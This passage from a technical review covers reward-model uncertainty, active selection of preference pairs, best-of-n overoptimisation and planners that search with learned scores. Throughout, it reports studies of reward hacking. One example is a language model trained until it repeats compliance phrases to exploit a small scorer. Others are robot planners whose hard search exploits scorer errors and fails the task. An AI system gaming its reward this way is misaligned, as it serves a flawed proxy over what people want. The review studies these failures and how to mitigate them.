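With 1,400 labels, all the active versions beat random choice by about three points, and α made little difference. The lead is between two and three standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive with three runs. With 3,500 labels, the best version led by 8.6 points. The paper reports this as a 14% improvement, but the figures in its table give about 16%. The random baseline did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, so single runs evidently vary a lot.

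The best result came from α = 1, which uses the variance least. At that setting, posterior uncertainty enters only through the Thompson draw. The study measured only the reward model's accuracy, so we don't know whether a language model trained on the better score would give better answers.

### When the aim is a full ranking

Jayasinghe and colleagues, whose convergence proof came up earlier, also compared six ways of choosing pairs for ranking 5 to 25 items. Three of them look one step ahead. For each pair, the computer works out how much some measure of the ranking would improve after each possible answer, then averages the two improvements using the predicted probabilities. One such measure is separation,

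1 − (average variance of the scores)/(variance of their means),

which is close to 1 when the differences between items are large compared with the uncertainty.

The simulated items had true qualities with an sd of about 15, and the noise in each judgment ranged from almost none to an sd of 10. The plain entropy rule gave the most accurate rankings overall up to a noise sd of 5, but the look-ahead separation rule did better at 10. With ten items and 100 comparisons at the higher noise level, the entropy rule left 9% of item pairs in the wrong order, against 7% for the separation rule. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that the entropy rule was choosing pairs for uncertainty that came from the noise.

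Entropy did better than one might expect from the table of three pairs, likely in part because every item had its own score. The feature difference d then has the same length for every pair, so an even match is usually a reasonable question. When the score depends on features, many even matches are between nearly identical items, so comparing them provides little information.

Looking ahead did not always work either. The version that tried to reduce the uncertainty in each item's rank did worst of all at a noise level of 5, and it is unclear why.

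### Judges with hidden biases

A language model can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but its preferences differ from people's. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how active selection can increase the error this causes. Suppose chemists choose the molecule with one extra ring 60% of the time, while a language model chooses it 70% of the time when the molecules are potent and 50% when they are weak. If half of the pairs contain potent molecules, the model's errors cancel, so its overall rate is 60% and a score that only counts rings gets the correct weight of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

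Now suppose a selection rule rates the potent pairs as more informative and uses them for 90% of its questions. The language model then chooses the extra ring 68% of the time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50%), and the weight rises to 0.75. Labeling more pairs chosen in the same way would narrow the reward model's uncertainty around this wrong value.

In general, a biased judge pulls the fitted weights in the direction of

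average of (judge's probability − human probability) × d,

taken over the selected pairs. This average can be zero for random pairs and far from zero for selected ones. Checking the judge's accuracy on random pairs beforehand would not reveal the problem.

Du and colleagues propose fitting the bias together with the score, using some human labels to tell them apart. With one weight for the score and one for the bias, let A be the information about the score weight, D the information about the bias weight, and C the overlap between them. The information left for the score after estimating the bias is

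A − C²/D.

If A and D are both 1 and C is 0.9, the remaining information is only 0.19. The rule selects pairs by this quantity and gives more weight to errors that would change which answers a search favours.

The test used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 language models as judges. Each trial used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from a judge. Regret measures how much worse a search does with the fitted score than with a reference score fitted to separate human labels. It uses the objective from the previous section, which is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the proposal distribution.

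| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Adjusted for bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Labels chosen by entropy made the score worse than it was with no new labels. This may be partly because Du and colleagues updated the score without a prior to restrain directions with little information. Adding only the new human labels made the score even worse, with a regret of 18.25.

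D-optimal design halved regret compared with choosing pairs at random, even without any correction for bias, and the correction reduced it by a further 19%. But at predicting human choices, the best rule beat random selection by only 0.05 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The correction also relied on 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and judge labels, which do not count towards the budgets. In simulations with little earlier data, the same rule did worse than a version that ignored the bias, because its estimate of the bias was poor.

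### Why random choice sometimes wins

Active selection has done worse than random choice in other studies too. BALD did worse in the study of asynchronous expert feedback, and Christiano and colleagues found that asking about the pairs with the most disagreement hurt performance on some tasks. Confusing label noise with epistemic uncertainty can't explain these results, as it does some failures of the entropy rule, because BALD and the rule Christiano and colleagues used both measure disagreement about the score.

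One possible cause is a poor early model. Every rule uses the current estimates of p and v, so a misleading first batch can lead to a badly chosen second one. If the model has the wrong form, the choice of pairs also changes the score it converges to, as in the earlier example of molecules with one or three extra rings. Random pairs at least represent the pool they come from.

Batches can also be repetitive, as Fathullah and Gales found when a rule based on p(1 − p)v did worse than random selection. The selected pairs may also be harder for people to label well, because two molecules that differ in ten ways are harder to compare than two that differ in one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore allow only pairs that differ in at most two features. They tested their method with simulated and language-model labels, so we don't yet know whether this limit helps people.

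The choice of test set can hide the benefit of active selection. Bıyık and colleagues simulated a robot that hits a falling capsule into a basket, and most random movements missed the capsule entirely. They warn that a test set full of misses can make random selection look as good as active selection or better, because random training pairs are mostly misses too. They therefore tested on a deliberately varied set. For a search, both the test pairs and the training pairs should come from the candidates it is likely to consider. A later section reports gains from labelling a planner's own proposals.

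Choosing some pairs at random is a precaution with little downside. In one of the tests by Jayasinghe and colleagues, with 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule alone covered 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing a fifth of the comparisons at random raised this to 72%, and the final rankings were about as accurate. A project can also set aside some of its random pairs to check whether its selection rule helps.

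## Picking the best of many language-model answers

In best-of-n search, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Nobody labels the chosen answer afterwards, so the search gains nothing by exploring, and it may do better to penalize answers with uncertain scores. In a test with a thousand prompts and thousands of answers to each, people could rate only a tiny fraction of the answers, so most researchers use a second reward model to rate them instead.

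### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 90,000 of these labels. Each small model then selected the best of n new answers, and the gold scorer scored that answer.

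As n grew, the small model's score for its pick kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is overoptimisation. The gold score followed a simple curve,

gold score = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the language model's ordinary ones, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues settled on this form with data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger small models and more labels both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the small models barely beat chance.

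Yang and colleagues give an extreme example from reinforcement learning, which can push a language model further than best-of-n. The prompt asked for a company that gives back to the community. After long training, the end of the model's answer repeated phrases about ensuring quality and compliance over and over. The answer received 7.1 from the small scorer and −0.9 from the gold scorer.

### Measuring the pressure

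Researchers usually measure how hard best-of-n selects by

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation uses u, the fraction of all possible answers that score below a given answer. This fraction is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary answer and has density nu^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL divergence is the average of log(nu^(n−1)) over the best-of-n picks, which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.4 for n = 12,500, and raising the divergence by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many answers.

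The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. In general the formula is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows how loose the bound can be with the example of a language model that has only two possible answers, equally likely. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the measure can't be used to compare different kinds of search.

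### Why quality can fall

Quality can keep rising with n, the number of answers sampled, even when the score has errors. Suppose true quality and the score's error are independent Gaussians, each with a variance of 1. Then, on average, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising with n, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall in quality must have another cause, and they mainly attribute it to answers unlike those the small model was trained on.

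Here is an invented case. Of a language model's answers, 99% are of a familiar kind, with a mean quality of 0 and an sd of 1, and the score's error for them has an sd of 0.5. The other 1% are strange. Their quality is always −2, but the reward model has seen nothing like them, so its error has an sd of 3. If the errors are Gaussian, the average quality of the chosen answer is roughly as follows:

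| n | Score only | Score minus 1 sd | Score minus 2 sd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 12,500 | −1.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

A set of 100 answers typically includes one strange answer, which seldom wins. A set of 12,500 includes about 125, and by chance at least one of them usually outscores every familiar answer. A penalty of one sd delays the fall, and a penalty of two sds delays it past the end of the table. The penalty works because the model gives strange answers a larger sd than familiar ones. If every answer had the same sd, the penalty would not change their ranking.

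More labels would also help, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-scorer design with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 labels. They increased n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score reached. With M labels, this peak grew roughly as √(log M). If that rule alone held, doubling the gain from 100 labels would take 100 million labels.

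The rule comes from a simplified model in which the qualities of answers are independent Gaussian draws. There the gain in quality cannot exceed

sd × √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where sd is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, pressing harder cannot raise this limit. The data do not settle the exact form, since log M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest model). But they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M, at 0.571. The pattern also survived noise in the labels that reversed a third of them.

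### The Laplace experiment

Yang and colleagues tested whether a penalty based on Laplace uncertainty prevents the fall. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated the answers, a 70-million-parameter reward model scored them, and a 7-billion-parameter model fitted to human preferences served as the gold scorer. For each training prompt, the language model generated two answers and the gold scorer labeled one as preferred. Yang and colleagues fitted the reward model to these labels, then applied the Laplace approximation to its adapter weights.

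For the test, the language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Sorting a prompt's answers by score gives the result for every n at once. The answer in place i from the bottom is the best of a random group of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(12,500, n),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. Averaging the gold scores with these weights covers every possible group. At n = 12,500 there is only one group, so the far end of the curve, where overoptimisation is worst, depends on a single answer per prompt.

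With v as the variance of an answer's score, the two penalised scores were

r − k√v and r − kv,

and k ranged from 1 to 10 in the main tests. Without a penalty, the gold score of the chosen answers began to fall at large n. Both penalties improved it considerably. They performed about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance version at smaller n. In further tests with k up to 30, the larger penalties hurt the sd version more.

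Yang and colleagues also trained several small scorers from different random starts and averaged their scores. This ensemble did much better than a single scorer without a penalty, and adding a Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. The paper plots these gains as curves without giving numbers, so it is better evidence that the gains exist than of how large they are.

The combined version assumes that the members' errors are independent, even though the members were trained on the same labels and started from the same pretrained model. If five members have equal variance v, their average has a variance of v/5 under independence. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 0.6v, three times as large. The formula also leaves out how much the members disagree, and measuring that disagreement is usually the reason for training an ensemble.

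The tests include no comparison with a simpler penalty, such as one based on an answer's length or its distance from typical answers. If the variance simply rises with length, a length penalty might have worked as well without any Laplace calculation.

### Variance shared by every answer to a prompt

Both penalties use the variance of a single answer's score, although best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. As an earlier section showed, part of that variance cancels in a comparison. To separate it, write an answer's score as the average score for its prompt plus the answer's own deviation from that average. Then

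variance of the score = shared variance + own variance + 2 × covariance.

The shared variance is the uncertainty in the prompt's average, and it is the same for every candidate. Labels that compare two answers to one prompt do not reduce it, so it could be large. Yang and colleagues do not report it separately.

The effect of the shared variance depends on the penalty. Suppose the shared variance is 9, two answers have variances of their own of 0.25 and 4, and the covariances are zero. With k = 1, the variance penalty separates the answers by 3.75, with or without the shared variance. The sd penalty should separate them by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, but the shared variance reduces this to √13 − √9.25 = 0.56. When the shared variance c is large, √(c + v) is approximately √c + v/(2√c), where v is now the answer's own variance. The sd penalty then acts like a weak variance penalty, which may be why the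 two penalties performed so similarly.

A negative covariance can even make either penalty favour the answer whose relative standing is less certain. If the covariance is −2.5 for the second answer, that answer's total variance is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, compared with 9.25 for the first.

Subtracting the average gradient of the prompt's candidates from each answer's gradient before calculating the variance removes the part they share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) centres the features this way when it discusses last-layer Laplace as an alternative to its own worst-case method. The aim there is to find the chance that an answer's true score is on the opposite side of the average from its estimated score. If the estimated score differs from the average by m, and this difference has standard deviation sd, the chance is Φ(−|m|/sd). Hong and colleagues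 avoid the shared part by giving a distribution to the pair's win probability instead of to each score.

### How large the penalty should be

Yang and colleagues treated k as a setting to try out. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. They imagine an adversary who may replace the posterior over an answer's score with a worse distribution, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice reduces the score to

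−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

which equals m − v/(2β) when the posterior is Gaussian with mean m and variance v. An earlier section found that averaging exponential weights adds a bonus of v/(2β) by accident. This is the same term with the opposite sign.

A variance penalty with k = 1 thus corresponds to β = 0.5, and one with k = 10 to β = 0.05. The penalty vanishes as β grows, leaving only the mean. As β shrinks to zero, the formula applied to an ensemble gives the lowest score of any member, but the Gaussian version can go below that. For example, if eight of ten members score an answer 3 and two score it −1, the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 0.25, the Gaussian version gives a penalised score of −2.9, although the lowest score from any member is −1.

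Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the cost of moving away from the original language model, but say the two need not match. Their paper contains no experiments. The derivation also assumes that the variance v is correct, so if v is four times too large, the penalty is too. Small ensembles estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of 71% for five members.

### Laplace compared with other methods

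*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: last-layer Laplace, an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight adapters, and dropout. The tests used three sets of training labels, with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for the two methods that need the most compute. The paper evaluates every reward model on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

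Each method gives every answer an interval for its score, and a prediction about a pair of answers counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. The main measure rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. Laplace did best on this measure in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, one of the three training sets. In the two models examined most closely, calibration was similar for all four methods, with an average gap between predicted and observed win rates of less than 10 percentage points.

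The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Laplace and the ensemble of small networks, which both keep the language model's features fixed, did well when the starting model was already a reward model trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They did worse than the two methods that also adjust the features when the starting model was a general-purpose language model. This fits the weakness of last-layer Laplace described earlier.

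The result is encouraging for Laplace, but *RewardUQ* drops the factor p(1 − p) from the standard Hessian to save time. That factor is at most 0.25, so in directions with plenty of labels the standard deviation is at most half its correct size. The printed formulas also use the same λ in a training loss averaged over the labels and in a Hessian summed over them. With 62,000 labels, the standard deviation in a direction without labels would then be about 250 times larger than the prior used in training implies.

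The intervals extend half an sd either way for Laplace and two sds for the ensemble of small networks, so the comparison barely tests whether either sd is the right size. The intervals are also calculated from the sds of single scores, which include the shared variance. *RewardUQ* does address this problem for ensembles, where each member can add its own constant to every score and inflate the apparent disagreement. It trains the members to keep their scores centred on zero, which reduces the effect. None of the tests used the uncertainty to select answers, so the method with the best intervals may not be the best for a search.

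Other recent methods train a network to output its uncertainty directly. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use pairwise labels to train a network that outputs a mean and standard deviation for each answer's score. Its accuracy on RewardBench averaged 79.8% over four categories, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 80.3% for an ensemble of five. The researchers then trained a language model by reinforcement learning, penalizing answers whose score distributions overlapped heavily with those of other answers. A second reward model, fitted to a separate half of the preference data, scored the language model's answers. These scores began to fall after about 3,000 training steps, compared with 1,500 when the ordinary model was used for training.

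This uncertainty mixes label noise with a lack of relevant training data. It rose when the researchers reversed some of the training labels and was highest near an even split, as label noise would be. It was also 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, where more labels would help. Mixing the two may do little harm when choosing an answer, but it would make the uncertainty a poor guide to which pairs to label next.

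Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, predict a range for an answer's rating and use held-out data to adjust its width so that it contains the true rating a chosen share of the time. To test their uncertainty estimates against other methods, they kept the half of the answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty under each method. On UltraFeedback, their predictions explained 79% of the variation in ratings within that half, against 63% for an ensemble and 61% for dropout. However, the range is guaranteed to contain the true rating at the chosen rate only for answers drawn from the same distribution as the held-out data, and a search for extreme scores moves away from that distribution. They leave tests in actual reinforcement learning to future work.

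### Checking against correct answers

Answers to mathematics problems can be checked without a reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counted how often the chosen answer was correct. To estimate uncertainty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, and the size of its error is used as the penalty.

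| Rule for choosing among 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the score | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the score alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% at a smaller n, then fell to 71.5%. The penalty prevented most of that fall, so neither overoptimisation nor the penalty's benefit is just a product of the gold-scorer design. The last row weakens the case for using the score, because choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets, even though the small network had seen only GSM8K answers.

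A penalty can therefore help by pulling the search back towards ordinary answers, even if it doesn't identify where the score is wrong. The Laplace penalty could be working this way too. An easy test would be to add a run that picks the answer with the smallest Laplace variance, whatever its score.

### What a gold scorer can show about people

Because the gold scorer both supplies the labels and judges the answers, this design can show whether a small model's errors grow under selection and whether a penalty reduces them. It can test millions of answers at little cost. But it measures agreement with the gold scorer, which has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

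Suppose an answer's gold score is its true quality plus an error, and the small model's score is the gold score plus another error. Suppose also that true quality and the two errors are independent Gaussians, each with variance 1. When selection raises the small model's score by 3, the gold score rises by 2 on average and true quality by only 1, so the gain measured by gold score is twice the real gain. As with language-model judges, more labels would not reduce the gold scorer's own error, and the Laplace standard deviation does not cover it.

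The fall in quality may also look different if people replace the gold scorer. The gold scorer is itself a fitted reward model, and the best of 12,500 answers may be as far from its training data as from the small model's. Its labels are also usually more consistent than human ones, because people change their judgments and disagree with one another. Aouad and colleagues added artificial noise but left a test with human preferences to future work.

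A few judges could check the penalty's effect directly by comparing the answers chosen with and without it for each of the 1,000 test prompts in the Laplace experiment. With one comparison per prompt, the standard error of the overall win rate would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to clearly distinguish a true preference of 55% for the penalised answers from an even split.

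## Searching with scores learned from people's own labels

In a robot simulator, people can label the robot's movements while the computer records how well the robot actually does the task. Researchers can therefore fit a score to human labels, search with it, and measure the true result, which a gold scorer cannot provide. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of models that score robot behaviour, calls the question of how hard one can optimise such a score "largely undeveloped" in robotics. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports probably the most direct test so far. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

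### How the planner searches

The planner starts from a cloned policy, a program trained to imitate recorded movements. It then repeats four steps:

1. The cloned policy proposes a plan for the next 20 time steps.
2. The planner makes 256 variants of this plan by adding random noise to the actions.
3. It simulates each variant and adds up the fitted score over the 20 steps.
4. It averages the variants, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and the robot carries out only the first action of that average.

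This method is called model predictive path integral control. Its standard weights are proportional to exp(r/β), the same exponential weighting as before, but r is now the score of a whole plan. Lowering the temperature β makes the search favor high-scoring plans more strongly. As β approaches zero, the highest-scoring plan gets all the weight, which is best-of-n with n = 256. When β is very large, all plans get equal weight and there is no search.

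In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) also gave a planner a score fitted to preferences. In numerical tests, the planner's movements matched those preferences. Bakshi and Bose varied how much a planner searched.

### How far the true gain can fall short

For plan i, let r_i be the score, J_i the true return in the same units, and e_i = r_i − J_i the scorer's error. Let w_i be the plan's weight divided by the weight it would have without a search, so that the w_i average 1. The search then raises the average true return by

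true gain = average of (w_i − 1)J_i.

The predicted gain is the same expression with r_i in place of J_i. Subtracting one from the other gives

predicted gain − true gain = average of (w_i − 1)e_i = average of (w_i − 1)(e_i − ē),

where ē is the average error. Subtracting ē changes nothing because the w_i − 1 average zero, so an error that all the plans share has no effect on the search. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

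|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ sd(e) × √χ², where χ² = average of (w_i − 1)².

The quantity √χ² measures how far the search has moved from the proposals. It is zero without a search, and √(N/k − 1) when the best k of N plans share the weight equally. If we know only sd(e) about the error, the bound cannot be tightened, because its two sides are equal when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to w_i − 1.

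For example, let the scores be Gaussian with an sd of 1, and let the error have an sd of 0.6:

| Plans sharing the weight, out of 256 | √χ² | Predicted gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 1.65 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 1.97 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | −6.8 |

The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible pattern of errors. If the errors were Gaussian and independent of the true return, picking the highest-scoring plan would give an average true gain of 1.8. But the error pattern is unknown during planning, and a robot makes hundreds of choices, any of which could involve a bad pattern.

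**When not to search.** The same inequality limits the predicted gain to sd(r) × √χ². The guaranteed gain is therefore at most

(sd(r) − sd(e)) × √χ².

If sd(e) is at least as large as sd(r), no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally. Since labels don't determine the scale of the scores, Bakshi and Bose convert true returns into the scorer's units by least squares. This makes sd(e) equal to sd(r)√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between score and true return over the proposals. The planner can then guarantee a gain only if ρ is positive.

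**The best temperature.** Below that threshold, the planner should maximise the predicted gain minus sd(e)√χ². Setting the derivative with respect to each w_i to zero shows that r_i − sd(e)(w_i − 1)/√χ² must be the same for every plan with a positive weight. The weights therefore rise in a straight line with the score, and low-scoring plans get none:

w_i = max(0, (r_i − c)/β), with β√χ² = sd(e).

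The constant c makes the weights average 1. The planner can compute β√χ² from its own weights, so it can lower β until this product falls to sd(e). In the example, this rule excludes just under half the plans and guarantees a gain of 0.38, more than in any row of the table.

### How many labels are enough

For a linear score, Bakshi and Bose combine the threshold with a known bound on the error of the fitted weights. Leaving out a small regularisation term, a gain can be guaranteed with probability 1 − δ once the number of labels exceeds

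constant × C_q × (K + log(1/δ)) / (γ² sd(r)²).

K is the number of features, and γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) for any pair the model allows. C_q is the largest ratio, in any direction, of the variance of the proposals' features to the mean squared feature difference in the labelled pairs. If the proposals vary ten times as much as the pairs in some direction, the search needs ten times as many labels.

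The formula is too loose to set a budget. If score gaps can reach 5, γ is 0.0066 and 1/γ² is more than 22,000. The formula is more useful for explaining why a label count alone is a poor guide to safety, since labels far from the planner's proposals leave C_q large.

The Laplace approximation would give a direct estimate of the error spread. The following calculation is not in Bakshi and Bose's paper, and their experiments don't test it. For a linear score, plan i's error relative to the average is (θ̂ − θ)·(φ_i − φ̄), where φ̄ is the average of the proposals' features. The squared error spread is therefore (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ_q(θ̂ − θ), where Σ_q is the covariance matrix of those features. Under the Laplace posterior, θ̂ − θ has mean zero and covariance H⁻¹, so the expected squared spread is

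tr(Σ_q H⁻¹).

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This quantity is also the average Laplace variance of the difference between a plan's score and the mean score, so uncertainty shared by all the scores cancels. Applying the threshold means comparing this quantity with the variance of the scores themselves, θ̂ᵀΣ_qθ̂.

In the ring example, the weight after ten labels is 0.897, with a variance of 0.327. If the candidates also differ in toxicity, which no label has tested yet, the toxicity weight is 0 with the prior variance of 1. When the number of rings has a variance of 1 among the candidates, and toxicity has a variance of t and is uncorrelated with the number of rings, the scores have a variance of 0.80 and the expected squared error is 0.33 + t. The planner should not search if t is above about 0.48. After 100 labels about rings, again with 80% wins, this limit rises to 1.65.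 More labels like these cannot raise it above 1.92, so a search among candidates that vary more than that in toxicity needs labels about toxicity.

The actual squared spread may exceed its expected value. Its posterior variance is 2 tr((Σ_q H⁻¹)²), so a careful planner could add two standard deviations to the expected value.

All of this assumes that the model is right. The trace shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, even if the features omit something that people care about. The sandwich covariance would not correct for a missing feature either.

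### Harder search, worse results

Bakshi and Bose estimated uncertainty with ensembles of five small neural networks instead of the Laplace approximation, and all their robots were simulated. For two running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, they used existing crowd-worker labels for 2,000 pairs of clips per robot. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper.

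In the other main tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. Most labels for the arm came from a noisy simulated teacher. The only human labellers were the two authors, who compared pairs of drawer and plate clips without seeing the true returns. Each labelled 300 pairs of drawer clips, and their choices matched the true ranking on almost 98% of the pairs they could decide.

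The table gives the true return averaged over 10 to 20 runs for most entries and 50 runs for the calibrated search on the arm. The calibrated search uses a rule explained below.

| | HalfCheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
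| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Gentle search (β = 3) | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search (β = 0.01) | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Hard search with the fitted scores did worse than the cloned policy in every column. The largest drop was 76%, with human labels on the drawer. Hard search never opened the drawer in those 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs.

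The planner used the simulator's exact physics, so it made no errors in predicting where its actions would lead. The scorer's errors only partly explain the result in Hopper, because hard search reduced the return there even with the true reward. The robot often fell over after the 20 steps that the planner looks ahead.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search reached 948 on the drawer, better than the cloned policy, but still fell to 319 on the plate. Human labels were not always worse than simulated ones. On the same 300 plate pairs, hard search reached 1,066 with human labels and 499 with simulated ones.

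Search did help on the window task. The return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with a hard search, regardless of the number of labels. Adding noise to the cloned plan lowered the true return by only about 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 on the other tasks. Selecting by score then raised it by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, which more than made up for the noise.

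Within each task, true return followed nearly the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found for language models. It rose at first and then fell for the running robots, but fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks.

Changing the planner did not remove the problem. A scorer that used camera images predicted held-out labels with 87% accuracy, against 88% for the original, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. Return also fell under harder search when the planner used learned physics instead of the simulator's.

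Picking one action from several noisy copies of the cloned action also failed. When a scorer trained on 500 pairs picked its favorite of 16 copies, that copy did worse than a single random one on both the drawer and the plate. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in robot policies that take images and written instructions. Softer selection and calibrated weights reduced the failure only in some conditions.

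### The pairs that people called ties

The score fitted to 300 human labels predicted held-out labels better than any other score in the study, with an accuracy of 0.97, but it was the worst one to search with.

Bakshi and Bose traced this to the 55 pairs that the labeller had called ties. They had entered each tie as half a win for each clip, which treats the two as equally good. As a control, they ranked the clips in all 300 pairs by true return, and hard search then opened the drawer in 6 runs out of 10. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they instead dropped the 55 ties and kept the true rankings for the other 245 pairs, it never opened the drawer.

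A planner needs to distinguish touching the handle from nearly reaching it, but clips of the two can look much alike. In one recorded run, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The accuracy of 0.97 could not reveal this problem, because a tie has no right answer to predict.

This strengthens the earlier warning about dropping ties. The labels could be nearly perfect on the pairs the labeller was willing to decide and still lack the information the search needed. Requiring an answer to every pair might recover some of that information, if people guess right more than half the time when unsure, but closer camera views might help more.

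### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how well a score ranks the proposals a planner chooses among. The drawer scorer with 500 simulated labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but over the planner's 256 proposals its score had a correlation of just 0.07 with true return. By the formula above, the sd of its error was 99.8% of the sd of its scores, so almost no gain could be guaranteed. The Hopper scorer had a step-by-step correlation of only 0.08 on its training data, but its correlation over the proposals was 0.66.

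The mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues contains a similar case with real people and a real robot. They fitted a linear score to 15 actively chosen comparisons, and it predicted 62% of later choices, the same as a Gaussian process trained on random pairs. These accuracies are rough, but they would have given no reason to prefer either score for a search. Yet people rated the linear score's best shot 3.4 out of 9, and the Gaussian process's best shot 5.1. A linear score is always highest at the edge of the allowed speeds and angles, so its best shot missed any target in the middle.

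Ensemble disagreement was also an unreliable warning for the planner, understating the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8 (almost 8 in variance). Bakshi and Bose attribute this to mistakes shared by networks trained on the same labels. A Laplace posterior is also computed from those labels, so it could well understate the error spread for the same reason, though nobody has measured this here.

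Subtracting one ensemble standard deviation from the average score, as a cautious search would, worked on one kind of failure, in which the scorer's estimate for the movements the robot actually made rose while the true return fell. This failure occurred on the drawer task with 500 simulated labels, where the subtraction raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801 and the drawer opened every time. Bakshi and Bose infer that the planner was reaching unfamiliar positions that the networks overrated by different amounts.

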